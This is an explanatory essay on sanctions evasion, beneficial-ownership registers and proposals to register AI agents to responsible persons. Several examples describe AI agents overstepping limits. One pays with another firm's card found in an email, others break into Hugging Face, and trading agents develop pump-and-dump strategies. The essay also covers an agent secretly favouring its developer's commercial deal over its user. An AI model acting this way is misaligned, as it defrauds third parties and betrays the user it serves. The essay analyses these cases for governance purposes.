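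Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred Sentimare Enterprises, a Cypriot company he ultimately owned, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four young children as its only beneficiary. On paper, he no longer owned it. OFAC, which had listed him in December 2022, concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from passing through American banks. In June 2024 the United States put Sentimare and all four foundations on the list by name.

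OFAC could do this because its power to freeze property does not depend on the 50 Percent Rule. The law covers any "interest" a blocked person has in property, and OFAC looks past formal ownership to find that interest. Its 2026 guidance gives banks and investors warning signs, none of them conclusive, such as a transfer to a relative, a price no stranger would accept, a new owner with no relevant experience, or a sale just before or after a sanctions listing.

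The costliest example so far involves Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch whom OFAC listed in April 2018. OFAC (2025) recounts that executives of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, met him at his estate in France in 2016. After the listing, the firm kept managing an investment for him until May 2021 through his nephew, whom it knew to be his proxy. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC replied that GVA knew whose money it was, and imposed a penalty of $215,988,868, which also covered the firm's failure to comply with a subpoena.

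Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026) describes a similar case. IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, had legal advice and written assurances that its investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions. It still paid about $11.5 million to settle, because senior staff knew the money came from Kerimov. The law firm concludes that the 50 Percent Rule is now "a floor, not a ceiling". In practice, OFAC has moved some way towards the European approach without adopting a formal control test.

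These cases are convincing evidence about people who knew the oligarch personally, but much weaker evidence about a bank that sees only the name of a Liechtenstein foundation and has never heard of the children. Even OFAC can take a long time to make the connection publicly. In June 2022, it issued a notice blocking Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust with more than $1 billion in which Kerimov had an interest, four years after it listed him.

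### One ship, one company

Owners who expect to lose companies to sanctions can also form them in bulk. Shipowners have long limited their liability by putting each vessel in its own company, much as Carlton did with his taxis. Since 2022, owners in the Russian oil trade have also used this structure to limit their losses from sanctions. Much of the oil travels on ageing tankers, often called the shadow fleet, and many of these belong to companies whose only asset is one ship.

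If one person owns thirty tankers through thirty such companies and OFAC lists only one company by name, the other twenty-nine ships can sail as before. The owner can also rename the thirtieth ship and transfer it to a new, unlisted company. Forming that company costs very little compared with the value of a single cargo. But if OFAC lists the owner himself, the 50 Percent Rule applies to all thirty companies on the same day, and to any he forms later. Changing names doesn't get around the rule, because it is based on common ownership.

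The advantage depends on showing that one man owns all thirty companies. Governments can partly avoid this problem with ships, because a large merchant ship has an International Maritime Organization identification number that stays with the hull through every change of name, flag and owner. Sanctions lists can include that number, so a port or an insurer can recognise a listed tanker regardless of its papers. Companies have registration numbers too, but a replacement company gets a new one. In this respect, a new copy of an AI agent is closer to a new company than to a renamed ship.

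Scottish limited partnerships show how quickly a cheap legal form can spread once people find a use for it. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, they were originally meant for farmers and were little used until a scheme moved $20 billion of dirty money out of Russia between 2010 and 2014. More of them were then created in seven years than in their first hundred. They fell out of favour in 2017, when the UK made them report their beneficial owners. The Alliance was campaigning for strict reporting rules in America, so it had reason to emphasise this success, but it concedes that money launderers were already starting to move to other exempt vehicles.

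## How ownership rules look for the human behind a company

Britain's reporting rule for Scottish partnerships was its version of an international standard set by FATF. FATF cannot pass laws, so it publishes recommendations that governments write into national law, and teams of assessors grade the results. Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts. FATF adopted the current recommendations in February 2012 and has amended them regularly since, most recently in June 2026.

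FATF tightened Recommendation 24 in March 2022, partly because countries had scored poorly on it. Fewer than half complied or largely complied, and only 9 per cent met the standard for preventing the misuse of companies in practice. FATF found that in many countries nobody collected or properly checked the beneficial owner's name, either when a company was formed or later.

### Companies, registers and banks

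A list of shareholders records only legal ownership, so Kestrel's list can be accurate and still name only Paul Reed. The authorities need separate information about beneficial owners to learn about Greta Holm. FATF requires countries to obtain this information from several sources, because its assessments suggested that countries relying on one source were worse at preventing misuse.

The first source is the company, which must find out who its beneficial owners are, keep that information current, and give it to the authorities and to banks. FATF advises governments to consider whether companies have the power to make shareholders disclose whom they hold their shares for. Without that power, Harbour Vans could write to Kestrel, get no reply, and truthfully record that it doesn't know who its beneficial owners are.

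The second source is a register kept by a public body, or an "alternative mechanism" that gives the authorities rapid and efficient access. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, an analysis by a non-profit group that promotes ownership registers, calls this an important step but notes that it falls short of a clear duty to set up a central register. A country may rely instead on the files of gatekeepers, businesses such as banks that must check who a customer is before serving them. The OECD's *Effective Beneficial Ownership Frameworks Toolkit* (2024) lists this approach as an option. The authorities would then find no gatekeeper file on a company that has never dealt with a gatekeeper in that country.

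Countries must add other sources, such as information from regulators and stock exchanges, where the risks justify them. Wherever the information is held, it must identify the person and show how they own or control the company. FATF suggests that about a month is a reasonable time for recording a change.

The 2022 revision also restricted bearer shares, which have long let owners keep their names off company papers. A bearer share belongs to whoever holds the certificate, so an owner can sell a company by handing over its share certificates. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* describes a ban on issuing new bearer shares and a requirement to convert existing ones or immobilise them, for instance by depositing them with a regulated custodian.

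The standard allows nominees, but with conditions. A country can require them to disclose their status and who instructs them, require them to get a licence, or ban them. In a country that permits them, Paul Reed would have to tell Kestrel and the register that he acts for Holm, or hold a licence and keep a record of her identity.

### Ownership, control, then a manager

The search for a beneficial owner usually begins with shareholdings. A country may set a threshold, which FATF caps at 25 per cent, and treat anyone whose direct or indirect stake reaches it as a beneficial owner. It may set a lower threshold for riskier industries or types of company. Open Ownership's *Beneficial ownership in law* recommends low thresholds and publication of each owner's exact percentage. It also advises governments to explain clearly how to calculate an indirect stake.

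Suppose Kestrel is a foreign company and both businesses have taken on investors. Holm now owns 60 per cent of Kestrel, and Kestrel owns 40 per cent of Harbour Vans. Dozens of small investors hold the rest. One way to calculate her stake in Harbour Vans is to multiply along the chain:

60% × 40% = 24%

That is her share of any profits that Harbour Vans pays out and Kestrel passes on. It falls just below a 25 per cent threshold, although she controls by far the largest block of votes. British law instead treats someone with a majority stake in a company as holding everything that company holds, so Holm counts as holding 40 per cent of Harbour Vans, well above the threshold.

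If Holm instead owns 40 per cent of Kestrel and Kestrel owns 80 per cent of Harbour Vans, multiplication gives her 32 per cent, which is enough. The British method gives her nothing, because 40 per cent of Kestrel is not a majority, unless she dominates Kestrel in some other way. A 2024 EU regulation combines the two methods. It multiplies stakes along each chain and adds the results, but also takes account of who controls the companies in the chain. It would identify Holm in both versions.

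The next step is to look for control by other means. Some shares may carry more votes than others. If Holm held 10 of Harbour Vans' 100 shares, and each of hers carried ten votes while the rest carried one, she would have a majority, with 100 of the 190 votes. FATF also lists the power to appoint most senior managers, and loans whose terms let the lender control the company, although an ordinary bank loan rarely does. If someone lives in a house that a company owns, investigators may have reason to ask whether he controls the company.

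A person can also control a company informally, through a relative or close associate. FATF concedes that these cases are harder to detect and will matter less when a register routinely collects information. That concession is significant because the sanctions cases involving nephews and children depended on this kind of control. A company can report its share classes from its articles of association, but it may have no written record of whose orders a shareholder follows.

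These steps differ slightly for registers and banks. The information in a register should cover everyone with a controlling stake in a company and everyone who controls it by other means. A bank checking a customer looks for other forms of control only when it doubts that the large shareholder is the real owner, or when nobody controls the company through shares.

If neither search finds anyone, the last step is to record a senior manager, such as the chief executive. FATF says that this does not change the definition of a beneficial owner. The entry gives the authorities a person to question, but it also means that the search for an owner has failed, so anyone using the record needs to know whether it names an owner or a manager recorded as a fallback. The fallback also depends on a human managing the company, which might not be the case if AI agents run it.

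### Four holders or five

The wording of an ownership threshold determines how many people it takes to avoid it. If the rule covers stakes of "25 per cent or more", it takes five equal owners, because four would hold 25 per cent each and all count as beneficial owners. If the rule covers only stakes of "more than 25 per cent", four equal owners are enough.

If a rule covers stakes of *t* or more, the smallest number of equal holders who can all stay below *t* is the first whole number greater than 1/*t*.

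| Threshold | Equal holders needed to stay below it | Stake of each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 5 | 20% |
| 20% or more | 6 | 16.7% |
| 15% or more | 7 | 14.3% |
| 10% or more | 11 | 9.1% |

Lower thresholds therefore help, but only by making an owner find a few more people he can trust.

If the five holders are independent investors, the ownership test correctly finds nobody, because none of them can run the company alone. If they have agreed to vote together, a country may add up their stakes, and FATF encourages governments to consider this. The corrupt official who split a company five ways with his family is harder to classify. The children may really own their shares, so the answer depends on whether he still gives the orders.

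The five holders may also be nominees for one man. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) gives the example of John, who owns 50 per cent of a company through five nominees with 10 per cent each. John is a beneficial owner, since his stake is twice the threshold, but he is hard to find. A footnote in FATF's draft guidance suggested that nominees with stakes below the threshold need not meet any disclosure or licensing rules, so none of John's nominees would have to disclose that they hold shares for him. Tax Justice Network wanted the footnote deleted and nominee shareholders banned outright.

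Its objection to the footnote is convincing even to someone who would not go as far as a ban. The threshold exists to separate important owners from unimportant ones, so it makes no sense to apply it to a nominee's shares before asking who really owns them. The group had complained about the ownership step before. *Drilling down to the real owners* (Tax Justice Network, 2020) warned that without urgent amendments, FATF and EU rules would help protect the secrecy of offshore companies like those in the Panama Papers, a large leak of files from a Panamanian law firm.

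### Trusts and foundations

A trust has no shares, so a percentage threshold doesn't work. In a typical trust, a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. FATF revised Recommendation 25 in February 2023 and followed it with *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (FATF, 2024).

The recommendation requires a trustee to identify the settlor, any other trustees, the beneficiaries, the protector if there is one (a person with power to supervise or replace the trustee), and anyone else with ultimate control over the trust. If a company fills one of these roles, the trustee must identify the humans behind it. A trustee who opens a bank account for the trust must tell the bank that he is acting as a trustee.

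This avoids the problem of the five holders, since a small share doesn't keep anyone off the list. But the list is longer and mixes people who have power with people who don't. For example, it includes both a settlor who still telephones the trustee every week and a grandchild who may never receive anything.

Foundations fall somewhere between companies and trusts. They have legal personality but no owners, and a board runs them. Where a foundation resembles a trust, FATF says that founders, beneficiaries and managers may all count as exercising control. If a register followed that approach, Vladimir Potanin's four Liechtenstein foundations would have to name their founders and managers as well as the children who were their beneficiaries.

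### The Corporate Transparency Act as Congress wrote it

The United States was late to adopt such a system. The Treasury explained in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (Federal Register, 2022) that few American jurisdictions made companies disclose their beneficial owners, which slowed criminal investigations. People were forming more than two million companies a year under state law. In 2021, Congress passed the *Corporate Transparency Act* (CTA), in which it compared layered companies to Russian nesting dolls.

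The CTA applied to companies created by filing a document with a state office, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. It did not cover most trusts, because they are created without such a filing. Companies filed their reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

A beneficial owner was anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the company, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. FinCEN's regulations counted senior officers as having substantial control, along with people who could appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board, and people with substantial influence over important decisions. This made FATF's last step unnecessary, because a chief executive already counted as a beneficial owner. It also meant that a company could submit a form that named its real chief executive but left out the person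 who told him what to do. That would be unlawful if the omission was wilful, but the form itself would not show that anyone was missing.

Congress excluded nominees, ordinary employees, people who might one day inherit a stake, and most creditors from the definition of beneficial owner. It also let a company report a parent in place of a minor child, so an owner who moved his shares to his young children might still be named on the form.

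The Act listed 23 kinds of exempt entity. Many, such as banks, insurers and companies that reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, were already regulated by federal or state agencies. Charities were also exempt, as were certain dormant companies with no assets and no foreign owner. The broadest exemption for ordinary businesses covered firms with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in annual sales and a physical office there.

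If Harbour Vans were an American business with 30 drivers and $6 million in sales, it would not have to report. Its parent, Kestrel, would, because the exemption covered a company's subsidiaries but not its owners. A large business could therefore own any number of empty subsidiaries without reporting them. Congress had some reason to accept this, since a firm with offices and staff is easy to find. But by allowing the exemption, Congress gave up the chance to map the kind of corporate group that a victim may need to understand.

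A smaller gap arose when an exempt entity owned part of a company that had to report. The company could give the exempt entity's name instead of identifying the people behind it.

The report gave each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document such as a passport. FinCEN could instead issue a person an identifying number to use on every report. The company also had to report its applicant, the individual who filed the papers to create it. FinCEN also counted anyone mainly responsible for directing the filing as an applicant, and required applicant details only from companies formed from 2024 onwards. An applicant might be a lawyer's assistant with no stake in the business, but could tell investigators who had ordered the filing.

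Congress wanted new companies to report their owners when they were formed and to report changes within a year. FinCEN's regulations instead allowed 90 days after formation for companies formed during 2024 and 30 days for later ones. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025. The regulations also cut the time for reporting any change in ownership to 30 days.

Someone who wilfully failed to report, or lied in a report, faced a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. An official or bank employee who leaked the information faced a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

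Those penalties reflected a choice to keep the database private. Federal agencies could use it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, foreign governments had to go through a federal agency, and a bank needed the company's consent. Journalists and private claimants had no access, so an injured cyclist could not have searched it. The Treasury has since exempted more than 99 per cent of the entities that once had to report, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

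### The British and European registers

Britain, by contrast, lets anyone search records of who controls a company online for free at Companies House, the government's company registry. Since 2016, most companies have had to identify their "people with significant control". A person qualifies by having more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or some other form of significant influence or control. The last category can also cover someone who acts through a trust.

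The public entry shows a name, nationality, country of residence, contact address, and month and year of birth. Companies House keeps the home address and exact date of birth private. It shows stakes in bands, so an owner with 40 per cent is listed as having between 25 and 50 per cent. Open Ownership recommends publishing the exact figure. If no one qualifies, the company says so rather than naming a manager.

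A searcher may also have to follow the chain from one company's entry to the next. If Kestrel were a British company subject to the same rules, Harbour Vans would generally report Kestrel as its controller, and the searcher would have to open Kestrel's entry to find Holm. If Kestrel were an unlisted company in Panama, Harbour Vans would have to identify and report any human behind Kestrel who met the tests.

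Britain began compulsory identity checks on 18 November 2025 and phased them in for people already on the register. Directors and people with significant control must prove their identity through a government service or an agent authorised by Companies House, such as an accountant. FATF distinguishes checking someone's identity from checking whether they are an owner. The British check can confirm that a person exists and has a valid passport, but not that they really own the shares.

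The EU requires every member state to keep a central register of beneficial owners. Under the 2024 regulation, which applies from July 2027, a person will count as a beneficial owner with a stake of 25 per cent or more, whereas the older rules generally required more than 25 per cent. The European Commission will be able to lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally to 15 per cent or less. Companies will also have to describe the chain of entities between themselves and their owners, so investigators won't have to reconstruct it one company at a time.

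A directive passed alongside the regulation requires register authorities to verify what companies send them and check the names against sanctions lists. Access is narrower than in Britain because the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in 2022, ruling that it interfered too seriously with owners' privacy. The new rules open the registers to officials, gatekeepers such as banks, and people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime.

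| | CTA as enacted | UK register | EU rules for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership test | 25% or more | More than 25% | 25% or more, lower for some riskier companies |
| If nobody else qualifies | A senior officer counts as an owner | The company reports that there is nobody | The company reports its senior managers |
| Who checks | The Act required no check before filing | Companies House or an authorised agent checks identity | The register authority checks the information |
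| Who may look | Officials, and banks with consent | Anyone | Officials, gatekeepers and people with a legitimate interest |

The British design works best for victims and reporters, while the American one protected honest owners from strangers who might want their details. The European test of legitimate interest is meant to serve both groups, but someone has to decide whether each applicant's interest is sufficient. The accuracy of these registers is a separate question.

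### What a complete report leaves unchanged

None of these ownership rules requires a company to have money. A British private company can start with £1 of share capital, and filing a full and honest entry at Companies House does not require it to hold more. Insurance requirements come from other laws, like the one that set the $10,000 minimum for New York taxis. A government could make registration conditional on capital or insurance, but that would be a separate rule, and honest small businesses would bear most of its cost.

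The rules also don't limit how many companies one person may form. William Carlton could have complied with the CTA by filing ten reports, each with the same FinCEN number for himself. The repeated number would have helped an investigator connect the companies, and the names of company applicants could have exposed someone who was forming them by the hundred. But an eleventh company would also have been lawful, and would have required only one more report.

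Short-lived companies are also difficult for the same system. FATF lists entities that open and close quickly as a risk that might justify a lower ownership threshold, but a lower threshold does little about their speed. Under FinCEN's original timetable, a company formed in 2025 had 30 days to file its first report, which was long enough to sign a contract, collect a deposit and pass the money on.

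## The case for registering agents to a responsible person

Supporters of registering AI agents want a system like car number plates, which reveal almost nothing to a bystander but let the police find the registered keeper. They think that when an agent does something consequential, such as moving money, anyone it harms should be able to find a person who is legally responsible for it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this thin identity, which means tying each AI action to a responsible human. It does not require anyone to decide how many agents there are or what goals they pursue. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the "know your customer" rules that make banks establish who their customers are. They think it matters for careless people as well as criminals, since a court cannot decide whether somebody took reasonable care until it knows who sent the agent. A regulator that licensed agents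 for medicine or finance would also need it to punish firms that skipped the licence. Thin identity is easy to evade, though. They write that starting another instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one.

### From an identifier to a register

Chan and colleagues explained in 2024 that existing records do not reliably identify an agent across services. A hotel site may give a booking agent an API token, a kind of password for software, but an airline cannot use that token to recognise the same agent. A user account identifies the customer but does not distinguish between that customer's agents. An agent can send its name with each request, but an impostor can send the same name.

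Their proposed ID pairs a unique identifier for the instance with attributes, meaning any information that might help someone decide whether to deal with that instance. They suggest that deployers start with a description of the system, a database of its known incidents, and links to any instances that started this one or were started by it. The ID must also withstand attackers who could alter it in transit, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections, which websites already use, deal with much of this fraud.

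In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to defraud people by phone, and it starts sub-agents with several deployers to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs would mainly save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, or run the agents himself, unless the telephone company refused calls from agents without IDs. Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials, and thought that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how much those agents could do.

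In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that the law should require registration. She starts from the fact that a claimant has to name a defendant and deliver papers to an address. A company that registers in an American state must supply its name, an address and the name of someone authorised to receive the papers, but an AI agent supplies no such details. This mattered little in mid-2025, when agents such as OpenAI's Operator stopped at each purchase so that the user could enter a name and card number. It will matter much more if agents spend days making contracts on their own, as their developers intend.

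Legislators would still have to decide who pays when a registered agent causes harm. They could make the user strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, or they could choose the developer. They could also let claimants sue the agent itself, though Hadfield notes that it would then need assets or insurance. Whichever they chose, claimants would need a reliable record of whom to sue. Hadfield would also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, so that cancelling the registration would quickly cut off its trade.

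Hadfield wants the register to be public because a private scheme can only govern the people who have joined it. For example, the cyclist whom Harbour Vans injured had not joined any scheme, and an agent can just as easily harm someone who has never agreed to a scheme's terms.

Her comparison with companies is less reassuring about whether claimants will be paid. She counts as an advantage the fact that company registration lets a claimant sue without tracking down the owners. But the cyclist who sues Harbour Vans still faces a company with almost no assets, and a register of agents built on the same model would often lead claimants to defendants with equally little money.

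### One payment, from order to investigation

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the most concrete proposal, which came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. They point out that investigators eventually traced the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, back to OpenAI. A criminal who covered his tracks, or an agent with no human principal, might be much harder to find.

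Suppose Harbour Vans wants an agent to buy parts for its vans. The company registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records Harbour Vans as the agent's principal and issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. This string reveals nothing by itself, but the registry can link it to the company. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user, so two services can't match their records. If the registry worked this way, a tyre dealer and a fuel supplier would see different strings for the same agent.

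The registry also holds an agent profile. Hadfield and colleagues expect its contents to vary by industry but propose some standard fields, which for this agent might read as follows.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Agent bill of materials | The models it runs on, the tests they have been through, and the company that provides the agent |
| Principal | Harbour Vans Ltd |
| Authorisation | May buy vehicle parts for up to £10,000 an order; approved by the fleet manager |
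| Other information | Purpose: keep the vans roadworthy |

The agent now orders £9,000 worth of tyres from a dealer. The dealer might not ask about identity for a £40 set of wiper blades, and for a somewhat larger order it might only confirm with the registry that the identifier exists. For this order it asks to see the authorisation field, and the agent permits the query. The dealer learns that somebody has approved orders of this size, but not who the customer's legal owner or representative is. A neutral third party keeps the principal's name, and its link to the identifier, in what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow. The dealer accepts a card payment and sends the tyres to a depot.

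Six weeks later the bank reverses the payment, because the card belonged to an unrelated haulage firm. The agent had found the card's details in a forwarded email. The dealer takes the identifier and its record of the order to a court, which finds enough evidence of harm to order disclosure. The escrow holder then releases the name of Harbour Vans, and perhaps the approval too, so the dealer can now sue. It releases nothing about the company's other purchases.

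It has also reached a company that already owes the cyclist far more than it can pay. Hadfield and colleagues want each agent tied to a "legal person", which can be a company, whereas Arbel and colleagues' thin identity requires a human. This difference decides whether the trail ends at Harbour Vans or continues to Holm. An agent register could borrow FATF's rule that the search continues until it reaches a human, or it could record the principal's company number and rely on the ownership register. Either approach would help the dealer find Holm but wouldn't make her pay.

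Pairwise identifiers also make repeated misconduct harder to notice. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent malfunctions and spams several websites. Each site reports the same ID, so the deployer sees the pattern and shuts the agent down. If each site saw a different ID, only the registry could tell that the complaints concerned one agent, so the sites would have to send their complaints there and someone would have to compare them.

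Hadfield and colleagues say that their scheme needs no new law or government body and could begin with companies adopting existing standards. That makes the scheme quick to try, but also voluntary, so it would cover the dealer, who chose to ask for an identifier, better than a stranger who never had the chance to ask. Hadfield's argument for public registration, made six months earlier, is a better guide to what strangers would need.

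### Putting the agent's authority in writing

The dealer in the example checked the agent's authority and was correctly told that Harbour Vans had approved orders of up to £10,000. Harbour Vans had not approved paying with another firm's card, but the dealer could not see that, and nothing stopped the payment.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop such payments before they happen. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, also starts with a register that ties each agent to a legal person. The public can look up an agent there but cannot see its principal's name. The company responsible for the agent then signs an Agent Workforce Mandate, which sets out what the agent may do, when it must ask a human, and how the company can shut it down. Some of its clauses are also written as code.

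Before each significant act, software called the legal interlock checks the act against the mandate. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible human, or forward it to another system that has the information to decide. Under a mandate that permitted payments only from Harbour Vans' own account, the interlock would have blocked the tyre order. If an order passed, the agent would show the dealer a signed credential that proved its authority without revealing the company's internal documents. Both businesses would keep matching records of the decision.

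Blycha and colleagues illustrate the current situation with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice makes payments for a bank, and Bob manages cash for one of the bank's corporate customers. They can connect to each other's systems, but neither can read the files containing the two companies' credit agreement while working. In the proposed design, both interlocks apply the same version of the agreement, and either company can withdraw its agent's authority immediately.

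The design also deals with sub-agents that disappear. An agent can pass on only as much authority as it holds, and each sub-agent gets its own entry on the register under the agent that created it. The investigators in Arbel and colleagues' household story could have used these records to connect the vanished agents to a principal, if the agents had registered. Blycha and colleagues concede that someone who runs a copy of a published model on their own hardware falls outside the system. Other participants could refuse to deal with that copy but could not stop it.

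The design is far more ambitious than an identifier and a profile, and nobody has shown that it works. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare it with existing controls. A duty to act reasonably is harder to turn into code than a spending limit, so they would leave such duties to a human reviewer, an AI model or a mixture of the two. A human reviewer is slow, and a model may make the same mistake as the agent it is judging. Blycha and colleagues also invite governments and companies to discuss building the system with them in commercial confidence, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

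Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects to designing any such framework in advance, arguing that nobody can foresee the complications. It favors letting agency law, the existing law on people who act for others, develop case by case. This is a fair criticism of an architecture with ten interlocking components. It is a weaker objection to a simple register, because courts can't develop the law through cases without a defendant, and a register helps identify one.

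### What current standards can identify

Engineers have already developed standards for connecting and identifying agents, although these legal questions remain unsettled. Blycha and colleagues review the main standards. The Model Context Protocol, revised in July 2026, governs how agents connect to tools and data. The Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents from different organisations exchange messages. OAuth 2.1 lets a user or company give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can check. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps a company keep track of the agents it runs.

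A business that uses these tools well can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter a system. It still may not know who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether the person who gave permission had the right to do so. Many agents may also share one registered connection, just as several employees might share one key to a building.

Banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, according to an October 2026 report in *American Banker* cited by Blycha and colleagues. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that banks had no agreed standard for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer had authorised, or deciding who is liable when something goes wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told prospective investors in November 2026 that it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind its user.

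The *Straits Times* reports that Singapore is exploring whether it could adapt the internet's domain name system to track agents, and whether it needs a national registry. Blycha and colleagues, who cite the report, would not let the companies that build agents control any such registry, because those companies would have an interest in what it recorded.

### Privacy and ordinary users

An agent that shops, books travel and answers messages produces a detailed record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues warn that someone might identify the user from the times and details of the agent's activity, even if its ID contains no name. Businesses could follow an ID from site to site, much as they do with cookies. A government could demand the records that link agents to people, or a hacker could steal them. Services might also use IDs to rank users, and unfairly refuse some because they resemble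 people who have caused trouble.

The August proposal addresses some of these worries. Different identifiers for different sellers would make tracking harder, and a dealer that needs only a spending limit would never see a name. Similarly, officials can search the EU's ownership registers but the general public cannot. But pseudonyms and escrow protect users mainly from the businesses they deal with. They offer much less protection against a government that can compel disclosure, or against a breach at the registry or the escrow holder. In those cases, protection depends on how little data the registry and escrow holder store, how soon they delete it, and how strictly courts control access. Hadfield and colleagues call for limits on collection and use but leave the details open.

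Honest users may also be falsely accused. If someone attaches Harbour Vans' ID to a fraudulent agent, investigators who check the register will be led to the wrong company. Chan and colleagues argue that investigators should not treat an ID as the only evidence or as conclusive, because an innocent user may not have the money or expertise to show what went wrong.

Registration creates friction for people as well as for agents. A website that treats agents differently has to tell them apart from humans, and Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people may therefore have to prove they are not AI. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for an ID from anyone who fails a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. A website might then mistake a person with poor eyesight for an unregistered agent.

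The usual reply is to require identification only where the stakes justify it. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and Hadfield and colleagues want similar distinctions for agents. Chan and colleagues would begin by requiring it for large payments and for services that let agents contact people, such as telephone networks. This would exempt most everyday uses, though an honest small business would still have to register before its agent could make a large purchase.

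People who run agents on their own computers pose a harder problem. If banks and shops required IDs that only large deployers could issue, these users would have to switch to a deployer or do without those services. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated way to obtain an ID, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. They also note that secure web connections became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines favoured sites that used them.

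Let's Encrypt is an encouraging precedent for adoption but less so for accountability. It can work cheaply and automatically because it only checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is, so a fraudulent shop can get a certificate as easily as an honest one. An agent register has to establish who is responsible, which costs more.

### When an agent also serves its developer

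A register of principals assumes that we can say whom an agent works for. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, doubts that an agent works only for its user. Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market an agent and continue to influence what it does while it appears to act only for its user. Lee describes this influence as persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the same term a few months earlier and also applied it to platforms and advertisers.

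*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty under agency law. The user may never find out, since the purchase met her instructions and she did not see the cheaper offer.

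Registration would not reveal this conflict of interest. The profile would correctly name the user as principal and show that she had authorised purchases of up to $500. Its bill of materials would name the agent's provider, but not show that the provider earns a commission. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* notes that developers and deployers are not currently required to disclose such conflicts and have no standard way to do so.

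Lee would adapt agency law to take account of developers rather than give up on principals. Stanford HAI would impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and health care. A commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, addresses a related question in computer-intrusion law: whose permission is an agent using when it enters a website? It would presume that the agent has its user's permission as long as it follows her directions, but not once its provider starts using the session for its own purposes. This is a sensible line, but in the shopping example nobody outside the company could easily see that the agent had crossed it.

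Beneficial ownership rules cover people who control a company as well as those who hold its shares. An agent's profile could also have a field for anyone other than the principal who can influence the agent's choices or profits from them. Like ownership registers, the field would depend on honest reporting by the companies with most to hide. But if a company reported falsely, a cheated user, or a regulator acting for many of them, could point to the false statement.

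Lee's objection therefore weakens the claim that the user is always the right person to hold responsible, but it does not weaken the case for a register. A stranger who has lost money to an agent is still better off knowing its user's name, and may be able to pursue the developer as well.

A more basic difficulty, according to Arbel and colleagues, is that an agent may pursue goals that neither its user nor its developer chose. A careful user may have had no practical way to foresee or prevent the harm. Making the user pay might compensate the victim, but it would do little to change how the next agent behaves. Arbel and colleagues therefore consider thin identity necessary but not enough, and also want the law to act on agents directly, through companies that the agents run.

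## The case for giving AI agents a company of their own

When a Walmart employee commits a murder at work, the law can punish the employee and, if the company was at fault, Walmart too. Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart. Walmart's managers usually did not order the killing, could not have foreseen it, and cannot watch every employee all day. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. Arbel and colleagues think many AI agents will be in the employee's position, so a law that holds only humans liable will often fail to deter anyone who could prevent the harm.

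The comparison depends on agents having goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues say an agent has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about some outcome, whether or not the agent is conscious. No one person chooses these goals. During training, a developer rewards the outputs it likes and the model generalises from them, not always as the developer hoped. Similarly, a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is allowed. Later training rewards the model for completing long tasks, which seems to make it more persistent. The deployer then adds standing instructions, and the user adds a request. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" strategies, pushing up a price to sell at the top, although nobody had asked them to.

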